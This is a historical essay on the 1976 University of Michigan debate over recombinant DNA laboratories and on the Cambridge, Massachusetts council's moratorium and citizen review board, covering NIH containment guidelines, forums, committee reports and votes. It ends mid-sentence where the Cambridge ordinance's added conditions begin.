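# The 1976 University of Michigan recombinant DNA debate and local public review of risky research

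## Why did a laboratory renovation in Ann Arbor become a public question?

In 1975 and 1976 the University of Michigan publicly debated whether to build laboratories for recombinant DNA research on its Ann Arbor campus. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms, usually to copy it inside a bacterium. Supporters expected new medicines, better crops and a much better understanding of genes. Critics, some of them biologists, feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread a disease nobody knew how to treat. The Regents, the university's elected governing board, approved the research in May 1976. Weeks later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the same question about research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and referred it to a board of residents. Both episodes are early cases of local public review,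 in which residents or local institutions, rather than a funder or national regulator, examine research done in their area.

The Michigan dispute started with a request to renovate three laboratories. The request was contentious because of the bacterium researchers planned to grow in them.

### Joining genes in a gut bacterium

Bacteria often carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy separately from their main chromosome. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) describes how researchers use them. They take plasmids out of the cell and cut them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular sites and can leave short "sticky" ends. They cut DNA from a second organism, of any species, into fragments with matching ends. When they mix the two, the sticky ends pair up, and another enzyme closes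 the joints. The researchers then put the enlarged ring into a host bacterium, which copies it, including the foreign gene, as it grows and divides. The carrier DNA, or vector, can also be a virus that infects bacteria.

Two research groups in California did the first recombinant DNA experiments in 1972 and 1973 (Brandt, 2025, *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*). Michigan had a direct link to that work through Robert Helling, a biologist in Ann Arbor. He had belonged to the Stanford team that put toad genes into bacteria, according to Porter's *Two Ways To End The World*, a hostile article in the Ann Arbor Sun. Helling hoped bacteria would serve as "factories" for insulin.

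The usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* called K12. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. K12 was convenient because geneticists had studied it ever since. But other strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine, and bacteria pass plasmids to one another.

K12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel. But it survives the passage through, Singer explained, so if a laboratory worker swallowed some, its plasmids might have time to move into the bacteria already living there. The safety rules Singer summarised therefore called for plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Even these could move if the host first picked up a second plasmid that can. Laboratory tests suggested that this sequence was very rare, although Singer conceded that some relevant information was missing.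 The rules also advised people taking antibiotics, or with certain digestive conditions, to stay away from the work until the condition had passed.

In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists, a lobbying group of scientists and engineers, listed possible dangers of transferring genes in *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research*, published in its FAS Public Interest Report. A bacterium that causes pneumonia could acquire resistance to penicillin. A fragment of animal DNA could carry genes that the researcher never meant to move, perhaps from a dormant tumour virus. Since tumours can take decades to appear, the accident might go unnoticed for years. Nobody could recall a living organism once it had spread, the way a manufacturer can recall a spray can.

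A fair reply to some of this was that genes from higher organisms had so far been copied inside bacteria but had no other visible effect there. If that remained true, it would remove some of the danger, along with much of the hope of making insulin in bacteria.

Molecular biologists looking at the same evidence disagreed about how cautious to be when the risks were unknown. Some thought the dangers speculative and the proposed rules excessive. The rules were meant to require stricter precautions for greater suspected hazards. The most worried biologists objected to using *E. coli* at all, and asked whether it would be better to spend several years learning to work with a more obscure organism. Improving the laboratory could not easily answer that objection, which explains why even a well-designed one did not satisfy everyone.

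### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

Scientists were the first to raise the alarm. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A student on the project described the plans at a course on Long Island, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to complain. According to Fredrickson, Pollack objected to moving tumour-virus genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg then began asking colleagues for their views.

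Two years later, biologists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its eleven members, several of whom did such experiments, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily deferring certain experiments, and to weigh carefully any plan to link animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded most of this research, to form an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

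That meeting took place at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. About 150 people attended, including 16 from the press and four lawyers, though Brandt describes the discussions as largely closed to outsiders. Participants agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. In *DNA issue*, a history of the dispute published in the student newspaper, the Michigan Daily, Norton (1976) instead told Ann Arbor readers that the conference had called for a moratorium. The conference did keep a ban on some experiments, but it ended the pause for most of the research.

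Turning the agreement into detailed rules took another sixteen months. The NIH advisory committee, whose members included the Michigan geneticist Ernest Chu, drafted a set in July 1975. Most of the scientists who commented on the draft thought it too lax. In early December the committee met at La Jolla, California, compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH director Donald Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final guidelines on 23 June. The agency's announcement, NIH (1976), described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

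For the time being, the guidelines barred researchers from using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or certain tumour viruses, transferring genes for potent poisons such as botulinus toxin, or releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. The NIH required two kinds of barrier for all other experiments.

Physical containment, which meant keeping organisms inside the room, had four levels with large steps between them. Until then, Fredrickson recalls, molecular biologists had handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug as the only protection.

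| Level | Main precautions | Comparable setting |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice | An ordinary research bench |
| P2 | Limited entry during experiments, no pipetting by mouth, care to avoid airborne droplets | A hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P3 | Inward air flow, safety cabinets, gloves | The laboratories that Michigan wanted to build |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, decontamination of all air and waste | The former biological warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland |

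Biological containment meant using hosts and vectors that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Ordinary K12 with suitable vectors was the lowest grade, EK1. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the vector genetically, for instance by making it depend on unusual nutrients, and show in laboratory tests that it almost never survived outside. EK3 required further confirmation from tests in animals and other relevant settings. Each permitted experiment received both a P level and an EK level, so that if one barrier failed, the other could still work.

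In late 1975 much of this second barrier had yet to be developed. Specialists who met at La Jolla that December expected suitable weakened hosts "in the near future". Singer reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. A university planning its laboratories before then had to rely on a safeguard that others were still developing.

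### Rules attached to grants

The original NIH guidelines applied only to the agency's own laboratories and the researchers it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The agency's power over other laboratories came from funding them, so a scientist whose money came from elsewhere could ignore the guidelines without breaking any law.

NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines to statutes, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily and the NIH could revise them quickly as evidence came in. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest, since the agency that paid for most of the research would also police it.

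Michigan researchers admitted from the start that the federal rules had no legal force, but they expected professional and financial pressure to make people comply, The Michigan Daily (1975) reported on 12 December 1975. Charles Overberger, the university's vice president for research, said that the federal health department, the parent of the NIH, would deny funding to anyone who disobeyed. This was a reasonable answer for a campus that depended on federal grants, but the university still had to decide what to require of people working there without federal funding, and whether the federal precautions were good enough for Ann Arbor.

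### The request to the Regents

Overberger had already taken up the safety question through a Microbiological Research Hazards Committee, known as the Folk Committee. In April 1975, two months after Asilomar and before the NIH had draft guidelines, the committee proposed a long set of policies and procedures. The university's Biomedical Research Council endorsed most of them, and officials then began setting up three more committees.

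According to Norton, the work was divided among three committees. Committee A, appointed by Overberger and the medical school dean John Gronvall, dealt with rebuilding laboratories for "low-to-medium risk" research. Committee C, whose members would be chosen later, would regularly inspect each facility's safety features once work began. Committee B had the broadest task, which was to recommend a university policy or review process that considered the social, ethical and legal aspects of research. Overberger also appointed its eleven members, all from the faculty and none from the city.

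The design separated the question of how to build from whether to build. This made administrative sense, but it let the building plans move ahead on their own timetable. In late 1975 the microbiologists asked the Regents to approve the renovation of three laboratories to the P3 standard. The cost was $306,631, and the scientists applied for a grant in that amount from the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH. The Regents approved the application and agreed to pay from university funds if the government refused. By Porter's account, the institute eventually covered all but $80,000.

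The date of this vote is uncertain. On 12 December the Michigan Daily placed it "last week", which would mean the first days of December. The Michigan Daily's *DNA issue* (1976), a retrospective published the following May, places the approval at the Regents' November meeting and the protests at their December session. The December report was much closer to the event, but its dating is loose. It has the NIH committee finishing its draft "this week", although the La Jolla meeting had ended a week earlier, on 5 December. November seems more likely. On either date, the Regents approved laboratories designed to federal standards that were at least six months from their final form.

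The Regents also approved the money before Committee B gave its advice on 22 March 1976. Accounts differ on whether the committee existed at the time of the vote. The Michigan Daily (1976) reported on 23 March that Overberger appointed it after the vote, but also reported in the same article that the committee had worked for six months, which would put its start in September. Norton's chronology also places the creation of the committees before the vote. According to a later Michigan Daily article, *Recombinant DNA* (1976), Overberger had asked Committee B to advise on whether the university should pay for the renovation. If so, the Regents had already decided part of the question before the committee gave its advice.

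The outcome was not yet fixed. The Michigan Daily explained in March that Committee B's report still had to pass Overberger, the faculty's representative bodies and the Regents before any rebuilding could start. Low-risk recombinant DNA experiments were already under way on campus, but the Regents' vote had committed money to a stricter class of laboratory, and so to the more hazardous work that needed one. A critic could fairly suspect that the university would find it awkward to say no after sending a grant application to Washington and pledging its own funds in support.

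News of the approval took the subject beyond the committees. Susan Wright, who taught in the humanities at Michigan, warned in the Michigan Daily that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might establish itself in a living host, and that nobody knew how DNA would recombine there. At a Regents' meeting in December, the philosopher Henryk Skolimowski objected that scientists were tampering with the nature of life and had neither the wisdom nor the moral responsibility to do it, a concern that safety equipment could not address. Several individuals and groups petitioned the board to wait until it had heard a public discussion, and the Regents agreed.

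## How did the University of Michigan argue the case and decide it?

The Regents had agreed to wait for a public discussion, which filled much of February and early March 1976. The Michigan Daily (1976) reported on 28 March that microbiologists and their critics argued in noon-hour panels and evening forums, where audiences loudly hissed some of the scientists. David Jackson, a Michigan microbiologist who wanted to use the new laboratories, thought the amount of open debate in Ann Arbor was unique.

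### The forum of 3 March

More than 650 people came to the Mendelssohn Theatre on 3 March for an afternoon and an evening session, according to the next morning's report in The Michigan Daily (1976). Speakers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Alabama joined Michigan's own researchers. (Norton later placed the forum in Hill Auditorium, but the report of the day is the better guide.)

David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and Nobel Prize winner, argued that recombinant DNA was already important for studying viruses linked to cancer and could lead to an unlimited supply of insulin. But he did not call the research indispensable: "We have lived with famine, virus and cancer, and we can continue to."

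Richard Goldstein, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, wanted society to weigh the known benefits against the possible hazards before the experiments went any further. Porter also quotes him telling a Michigan forum that sloppiness, apathy and carelessness are everyday realities of laboratory science, and that physical containment is therefore meaningful only where there is no danger to begin with.

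Jonathan King, Baltimore's colleague at MIT, was due to speak the next day but gave an impromptu speech in the afternoon. He called Baltimore's predictions "a series of social myths and half-truths" and said that spending money on environmental problems would do more good. Amid hisses, he claimed there was no evidence that viruses cause cancer. Baltimore called this foolish, since scientists did not yet know some of the causes of cancer. Both arguments were weak. Biologists already knew that some viruses cause tumours in animals, which undercut King's claim, but Baltimore's point about unknown causes was no evidence that viruses cause cancer in humans.

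King also charged that the researchers were not reliable sources of information about the social risks and benefits of their own work. "That's like a vinyl chloride manufacturer telling you the benefits of vinyl chloride," he said. Doctors had recently linked vinyl chloride, an ingredient in plastics, to liver cancer in factory workers. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a biologist who handled a dangerous organism would be among the first people it infected. But King's argument applied even if the researchers were honest, because the people who wanted to do the experiments were also the main source of estimates of the danger.

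Arthur Schwartz, a Michigan mathematician, said much the same of Jackson and his colleagues, who had "a stake in the research going ahead". The Daily's reporter thought Jackson's main strength in the debate was his command of microbiology and his main weakness was his obvious interest in the outcome. The university could hardly do without such people's knowledge, but it needed somebody else to check their conclusions.

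A week before the forum, Ann Arbor Science for the People, the local chapter of a national organisation of radical scientists, had complained in The Michigan Daily's *DNA* (1976) that both camps took great benefits for granted and argued only about the hazards. Its example was the green revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in poorer countries. The group said this had made peasants dependent on bought seed, machinery and pesticides, forced them to sell their land to large companies, and left more people hungry.

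That history is one-sided, since the new crops also raised harvests considerably. But the group was right that a benefit has to reach somebody, and microbiologists had no special expertise in judging who that would be. The group wanted the community to decide.

### Committee B's case for going ahead

Committee B, the faculty committee advising on policy, released its 54-page report on 22 March, less than three weeks after the forum. Its nine men and two women, appointed by Charles Overberger, had met on Tuesday afternoons and spent six months reading technical journals, attending public meetings and talking to colleagues, according to The Michigan Daily's editorial *DNA research is OK* (1976). Ten of the eleven members recommended that most forms of the research go ahead.

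They listed four hazards, which Porter summarises:

- Altered bacteria could infect people or animals.
- Unwanted DNA could come along with the intended gene and make an organism unexpectedly toxic, perhaps with effects that nobody would detect for years.
- An organism with new properties, even one useful in farming or medicine, could disturb an ecosystem in ways that are hard to predict.
- Somebody could use the technology deliberately to harm others.

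The committee thought that the draft NIH guidelines gave basic protection against infection and accidental toxicity. It accepted them "with some uneasiness because a risk remains, though it is small". The guidelines gave less protection against the other two hazards. Sealing a laboratory does not prevent harm from an organism that a company later spreads on fields or an army builds as a weapon. The NIH forbade the release of recombinant organisms for the time being, but this only postponed the ecological question.

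The committee weighed the risks against possible breakthroughs in making insulin and the clotting factor that haemophiliacs lack, and against better ways to fertilise crops and clean up oil spills.

To decide from this list, the committee needed an argument about how to act under uncertainty. It wrote that even after thorough study, the limits of prediction can "leave the future still clouded". But it rejected the conclusion that the university should do nothing, because "inaction is obviously itself action" and its consequences may be just as unpredictable.

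This argument is correct but limited. If the research led to plentiful insulin, a university that had blocked it would bear some responsibility for the people who went without in the meantime. So critics could not assume that a ban was the safe choice.

But two equally unpredictable choices can differ in how bad their worst outcomes are and in whether anyone can undo them, which the committee's argument about inaction doesn't address. A university that waits two years can still start the research in the third, whereas Schwartz feared that going ahead could lead to "an irreversible accident". Goldstein contrasted recombinant DNA with the pesticide DDT, which would eventually disappear from the environment: "if something gets out and survives, we will have to live with it."

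The Daily's editors also didn't answer the critics' objection when they endorsed the report. They compared the research to driving a car, crossing the street and taking a shower, which all carry some risk of catastrophe. But those catastrophes harm only a few people, and the critics were worried about an epidemic.

The committee did attach conditions, which The Michigan Daily (1976) described on 23 March. It adopted most of the NIH draft, including a ban on five kinds of experiment, and added two restrictions. It barred Michigan scientists from any experiment that required P4, the strictest physical containment. This ban restricted them little, since the university had no plans for a P4 laboratory and "the appropriate decision-making body" could lift the ban later. The committee also required them to use specially weakened organisms in every experiment once these became available, unless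 the experiment required other organisms. Even with this broad exception, the rule was stricter than the NIH's, which allowed ordinary laboratory *E. coli* for some work.

Finally, the report recommended that Committee C, the planned inspection body, include at least one member who was not on the university's payroll and at least one from outside biology. Overberger, as vice president for research, would appoint all the members, with advice from a council of health-science faculty. He would therefore choose the inspectors of a programme he was about to present to the Regents.

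Jackson was "very pleased" with the report and said he and other scientists "could live with" the NIH guidelines. Henryk Skolimowski, the philosopher who had objected at the Regents' December meeting, sensed that the committee had reached its decision independently of the public forums, though he said he would like to be proved wrong. The committee members had attended public meetings, but that doesn't show that anything they heard affected their conclusions.

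### The case for waiting

According to Porter, Susan Wright, one of the most active critics, thought the research should go ahead at the "appropriate time", when scientists knew more about biological containment. This put her closer to Committee B than the tone of the debate suggests. Both were counting on weakened bacteria, but the committee would start work before they were available and switch to them later, while Wright would wait for them.

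The leading candidate was a strain of *E. coli* called χ1776, which Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had "disarmed" by deleting some of its genes. Curtiss expected such strains to reduce the danger if researchers also used suitable physical containment. But he warned that much of the information needed to estimate the risk accurately was missing. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, expected trouble from events Curtiss had not accounted for. Schwartz said that foreign DNA might pass from the disarmed strain to an ordinary one that had contaminated the culture. He was not confident that the strain would stay disarmed after "years or even months of use".

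Wright was no more confident about physical containment, since people make mistakes and good equipment sometimes breaks down. Porter supported her with the university's accident figures. In 1975 its laboratories had 293 puncture wounds and cuts, 25 animal bites and 23 injurious exposures to disease organisms. It is impossible to calculate a rate without knowing how many people worked in those laboratories and for how long, but the figures show that small accidents were routine. A P3 laboratory would still depend on people following procedures.

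"Let the critics go look at the facts," Jackson replied. He said scientists were used to proving their arguments in public and published them in journals anyone could read. In the debate, he had used his technical knowledge to find errors in his opponents' arguments. But he acknowledged that, for the time being, estimates of the risk had to rest on experiments done under particular conditions. The critics were asking about other conditions, such as a contaminated culture, a tired technician or a strain that had been in use for a year. Published results could not settle those questions if nobody had yet done the relevant tests.

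The critics' arguments were also incomplete. Sinsheimer and Schwartz gave reasons to distrust a low estimate of the risk, but in the remarks that Porter quotes they did not offer a higher one. Wright's proposal needed some test of when scientists would know enough, or the delay could go on indefinitely. Her objection still seems the hardest for the committee to dismiss, because she asked for a temporary delay while researchers improved a safeguard that the committee itself wanted them to use.

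Robert Helling, who planned to do some of the research, had conceded that nobody had yet tried to make human insulin in bacteria because of the potential hazards. He was more dismissive of deliberate misuse, telling The Michigan Daily that it was a fallacy to think a maniac could use the technology, and that anyone capable of using it could presumably turn to a known disease such as bubonic plague instead. That argument is reasonable for a lone attacker in 1976, but it has little bearing on a government with trained biologists and years to work, which might want something that existing diseases could not provide.

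### Livermore's dissent

Shaw Livermore, a senior professor of history, was the only member of Committee B who voted no. In a short minority opinion at the back of the report, he worried about what would happen if the research succeeded and wrote little about escaped bacteria.

Livermore wrote that success would give people a powerful new way to alter life, and he saw that it could relieve much distress. But he believed that "the limitations of our social capacities" for directing such a power would lead to "awesome and possibly disastrous consequences". He thought people were already losing their sense of control over the changing terms of modern life and might be unable to manage this too. He had tried to picture the faces of those the research might help, and of those who might be overwhelmed by the ability to alter basic forms of life. He did not think scientific or quantitative proof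 could decide between them.

A letter to the Daily about the March forum described the same division more generally, as one between "utilitarians", who thought cost-benefit analysis applied to any human question, and "humanists", who held that some values cannot be traded for economic gains. The letter writer thought the forum had made this disagreement clear but had resolved neither it nor the question of safety.

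None of Committee B's conditions addressed Livermore's objection, because no laboratory design could. But his position was difficult to act on. Scientists in California and elsewhere were already developing the technique, so society would have had to manage it even if Ann Arbor had refused. He also did not say, in the published extracts, what would make society ready. The committee's point about inaction therefore applied more strongly to him than to Wright, since he seemed prepared to forgo the benefits indefinitely.

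The opponents were also weakly organised. Stars and Stripes (1977) described them as outgunned and noted that no one of high academic rank had stepped forward to lead them. Wright, an untenured assistant professor, became their chief tactician, writing to scientists across the country and cycling around town to organise meetings. Their weak organisation may have affected how widely their arguments spread.

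### The Regents' vote

Several administrative and faculty bodies approved Committee B's report and sent it to the Regents. The administration wanted a prompt decision, but citizen groups asked for more time, and the Regents postponed the matter for a month and attended an open discussion in early May. Norton reported that the opinions there differed only slightly from those at the March forum.

Seven of the eight Regents were present for the decision on 21 May. Overberger told them they had received expert advice and heard "a very wide discussion of the issues". Regent Paul Brown, a Democrat from Petoskey, found the evidence for the research "overwhelming" but moved to postpone the vote until June. The Michigan Daily's *Regents approve DNA research* (1976) reports that he wanted to hear two scientists who opposed the work and had been unable to address the board, because he thought the Regents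 "should be willing to go the last mile with these people".

His motion lost four to three. The Regents then approved Committee B's report six to one, so at least two of those who had wanted to wait also voted for the research.

Gerald Dunn, a Democrat from Livonia, cast the only vote against. He objected to the procedure because he thought that being "totally fair in hearing all sides" mattered as much as the research itself, and that the public needed more time to discuss it. Thomas Roach replied that the university had already heard the arguments against the work. Deane Baker praised the debate as an excellent exercise by concerned people, and David Laro said that to deny the legitimate pursuit of knowledge was "to deny the spirit of this University".

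Roach had a point, because the forums had given critics a large audience, the Regents had already waited once, and two more witnesses would probably not have changed the result when even Brown was persuaded. But Dunn was asking whether the hearing was fair, and it could have been unfair even if the result was predictable. Another month's wait would also have done the researchers little harm, because the university had not yet begun to rebuild the laboratories.

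Before the final vote, the Regents amended the proposal to require the university to review the NIH guidelines as they appeared, report its safety procedures to the Regents at least once a year, and obtain the Regents' specific approval for any high-risk experiment. Sarah Power, a Democrat from Ann Arbor, said the changes were meant to ensure "that the University community is consulted from time to time".

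The provision on the guidelines was necessary because the Regents were approving research before the NIH had issued its final version. Committee B had also left it unclear who could lift its ban on P4 experiments, and the amendment on high-risk work gave that power to the Regents. It was the most definite power they kept for themselves, although nobody at Michigan was yet equipped to do P4 experiments.

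Overberger said that renovation would start immediately. Billy Frye, the dean of the university's largest college, thought "the whole thing" had been "handled beautifully".

### Committee C's first year

After the vote, one committee directed the installation of safety equipment in three laboratories while Committee C developed procedures for reviewing experiments and inspecting the rooms, according to The Michigan Daily's *'U' group monitors research*.

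Research continued on a modest scale. Warner (1977), in *Researchers study DNA mystery*, reported that Helling and his colleague Margaret Lomax were copying genes from a green alga in *E. coli* to study photosynthesis. Roy Schmickel, a professor of pediatrics, hoped to isolate a single human gene by moving it into a much simpler genetic setting, and eventually to help reduce inherited disease. Schmickel saw little cause for alarm. He said that making new life was possible in theory, but that no current research involved it.

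Committee C reported on its first year at a meeting on 28 September 1977. *'U' panel monitors DNA studies* (1977), published in The Michigan Daily the next day, said the committee had approved five experiments at the lower levels of containment, two at P1 and three at P2. It had approved none at P3, the level for which the university had rebuilt the laboratories. Warner had written in May that the university had approved P3 research pending the renovation, but the September account is more convincing because it came from the committee's own review and identified the first P3 proposal, from Schmickel and his colleague Golder Wilson, as still under consideration.

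Few researchers had applied, and two P3 laboratories were still nearing completion, so the low number doesn't show that the committee was strict. Alvin Zander, the associate vice president for research, was surprised that so few had applied. Payne, a committee member, suspected that the faculty was wary of the bureaucracy involved in P3 work. If so, the review process may have discouraged some researchers from proposing experiments at all.

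The safety hoods, cabinets meant to keep experimenters and experiments from contaminating each other, are better evidence of what the committee did. A company hired by the manufacturers had already tested them, and Payne said the committee had no reason to doubt the results. Its members still preferred to have an independent firm test the hoods again. In this small case, the committee applied the principle behind King's complaint about vinyl chloride, that someone without a stake in the result should check it.

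Biological containment would be harder to check. For the new P3 work, committee members with microbiological experience would have to certify that the host bacteria could not survive outside the laboratory or in the human body. When John Gronvall, the medical school dean, asked whether the committee could monitor all the new experiments, Payne hoped so but warned that the biological checks "could get out of hand". Overberger suggested the university might eventually need a full-time expert.

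Paul Shrodt, who represented the local Ecology Center, found the Regents' instructions to the committee too soft. He wanted them to distinguish more clearly between what the committee recommended and what it required. He also asked the committee to consider holding a forum to tell the community about the new laboratories and the research planned for them.

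## Why did the city government stay out in Ann Arbor and step in at Cambridge?

### The appeal to Ann Arbor's council

After losing before the Regents, Michigan's critics took their case to the city council because an argument there would get the whole town's attention. They wanted citizens to take part in decisions that might affect their safety, according to Stars and Stripes' *Gene splicing a biological A-bomb* (1977). Donald Michael, a Michigan psychologist, suggested that recombinant DNA experiments belonged in national laboratories far from population centres, like some nuclear research. The critics' motion asked the council only to debate in open session whether the experiments were advisable on campus.

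Ann Arbor's mayor, Albert Wheeler, was a microbiology professor at the university. He was very worried about gene splicing, but he did not want a partisan fight over a complicated scientific subject. Eisendrath (1977) reports that Wheeler counted votes informally, found that the motion would lose, and quietly tabled it.

Ann Arbor had long trusted its university on technical matters, which may explain the council's lack of interest. But the council also had a more respectable reason to stay out, since residents had just been offered months of public forums and the elected Regents had made a decision.

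Wheeler returned to the subject in May 1977, a month after winning re-election by a single vote. Warner (1977) reported in *Wheeler to ask DNA curbs* that Wheeler would propose an ordinance at the council's meeting on 16 May. It would require anyone planning recombinant DNA research in Ann Arbor to tell the city the type of work, its risks and the safety arrangements. "We don't want to stop the research," Wheeler said, though he did want to postpone any P4 work. He recognised that an escaped organism would not stop at the city boundary and hoped for federal or state rules. The Michigan Daily (1977) noted that he expected the council to agree but had not yet asked any of its members.

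The fate of this proposal is uncertain. That September, The Michigan Daily described oversight by the university's Committee C and mentioned no role for the city. The omission suggests that no notice requirement was in force, but it is weak evidence.

Ann Arbor residents probably approached their council about recombinant DNA before Cambridge held its hearings, but their motion would not have regulated anything. Wheeler's ordinance came three months after Cambridge had passed its own. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) is therefore only loosely correct in crediting Ann Arbor with the first municipal effort to regulate the research. Its source for the claim is a history by Susan Wright, who had led the Michigan critics.

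### How Harvard's laboratory reached City Hall

Harvard, like Michigan, wanted to convert existing rooms into a P3 laboratory, but it publicised the plan far less. On 19 February 1976, while Ann Arbor was holding its forums, Harvard placed a short notice among the classified advertisements in the Cambridge Chronicle. Scheffler found that the notice announced a public meeting about research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA. The city required the meeting before construction could begin, and few people came.

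Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected. When a Harvard committee on controversial research considered the proposal, worried scientists invited Barbara Ackermann, a city councillor, to observe.

On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a weekly newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, told the paper there was no reason to single out Cambridge. People came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". The city manager saw no need to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue.

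One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed the article. Vellucci had built a career on baiting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. But Scheffler argues that he had serious reasons too. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had little say over the hazards of nearby workplaces, and he suspected that his own father had died of a disease caught at work.

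The Cambridge critics also had a much more prominent ally than Wright found in Ann Arbor. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had won a Nobel Prize, urged the mayor to act and made his case on national television.

### The hearings and the moratorium

The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its final guidelines. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and one city official came dressed as the American flag, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976).

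Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist, told the council that gene splicing had never produced a known dangerous organism. A councillor asked him what the hell he would do if it did. Mayor Vellucci asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the work were in his home town of Brookline, the dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor.

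Councillors asked whether there was zero risk, and the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. An ordinary council had no way to resolve the scientific dispute, but it could see that there was one. Cambridge Day (2026) quotes a more thoughtful remark from Councillor Saundra Graham, who reasoned that scientists must be deeply divided if politicians, "known to make crazy decisions", now had to settle the issue.

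Vellucci proposed banning moderate- and high-risk work for two years. On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium instead, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the council later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by another three months.

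Contemporary evidence suggests that the moratorium covered only higher-risk recombinant DNA work, although Scheffler writes that it covered all such work. Science for the People reported that autumn that it applied only to P3 and P4 experiments, and complained that lower-risk research was continuing at Harvard and MIT. Eisendrath also describes a ban on moderate- and high-risk work, and the city's instructions to its review board mentioned only research at P3.

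The group's complaint had some merit, because researchers did the supposedly safer experiments with few physical barriers. If the NIH had underestimated the danger of those experiments, the moratorium had stopped the wrong ones. The group also objected that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides at both hearings. If so, the university had more influence over the hearings than Vellucci's performance suggested.

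### A board of residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He explained how he chose its members in his letter of 6 August, City of Cambridge (1976). He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the city faced the question as a result of scientists' disagreement and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find experts who had not already taken a view. So he approached residents from different parts of the city and walks of life.

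The members included a structural engineer, a former mayor who had become a businessman, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. The city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, was the first chair. By Scheffler's account, another member was the Tufts sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose views were close to those of Science for the People. Sullivan had not entirely avoided people with medical training or existing sympathies, but none of the members was a research scientist.

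Cambridge Day reports seven board members, but Sullivan's letter lists nine, and Science for the People also reported nine appointments, so nine is the better figure for August 1976. The board may have shrunk later. By January the city had an acting health commissioner, which suggests that Comunale had left at least that post.

The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' biohazards committees, take questions from residents, and hire consultants with Sullivan's approval. It could only advise the health commissioner and had no power to stop an experiment.

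For four months the board met twice a week and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. According to Scheffler, the members wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Nobody could have literally met that standard in 1976, so the board must have settled for something weaker. On 21 December it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, under conditions stricter than the NIH's.

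The board considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit, so it did not take up the kind of worry that had led Shaw Livermore to dissent in Michigan. But it insisted that decisions about risks and benefits should not stay within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also thought its broad membership had protected it from an "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities would lose money or good researchers. Michigan's Committee B lacked this advantage, because all its members belonged to the faculty of the university that stood to gain.

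### The ordinance of February 1977

On 7 February the council turned the recommendations into law. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci first tried to ban the research completely. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance, making the vote unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

Cambridge relied on the long-standing public health power of Massachusetts cities to "remove or prevent" nuisances, sources of filth and causes of sickness. The council had no authority over national research policy, but it could act against a danger to the laboratory's neighbours, whoever funded the work. It therefore mattered that Vellucci treated recombinant DNA as a local health problem.

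The power was still uncertain in 1977, and officials in Boston and Somerville later doubted that they could use it as Cambridge had. The state's highest court settled the matter in the 1980s, after the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged a Cambridge rule on toxic chemicals. It held that federal legislation did not override stricter local health rules, and that health authorities did not have to give reasons for adopting them.

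Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, including people without federal grants. It also added the following:

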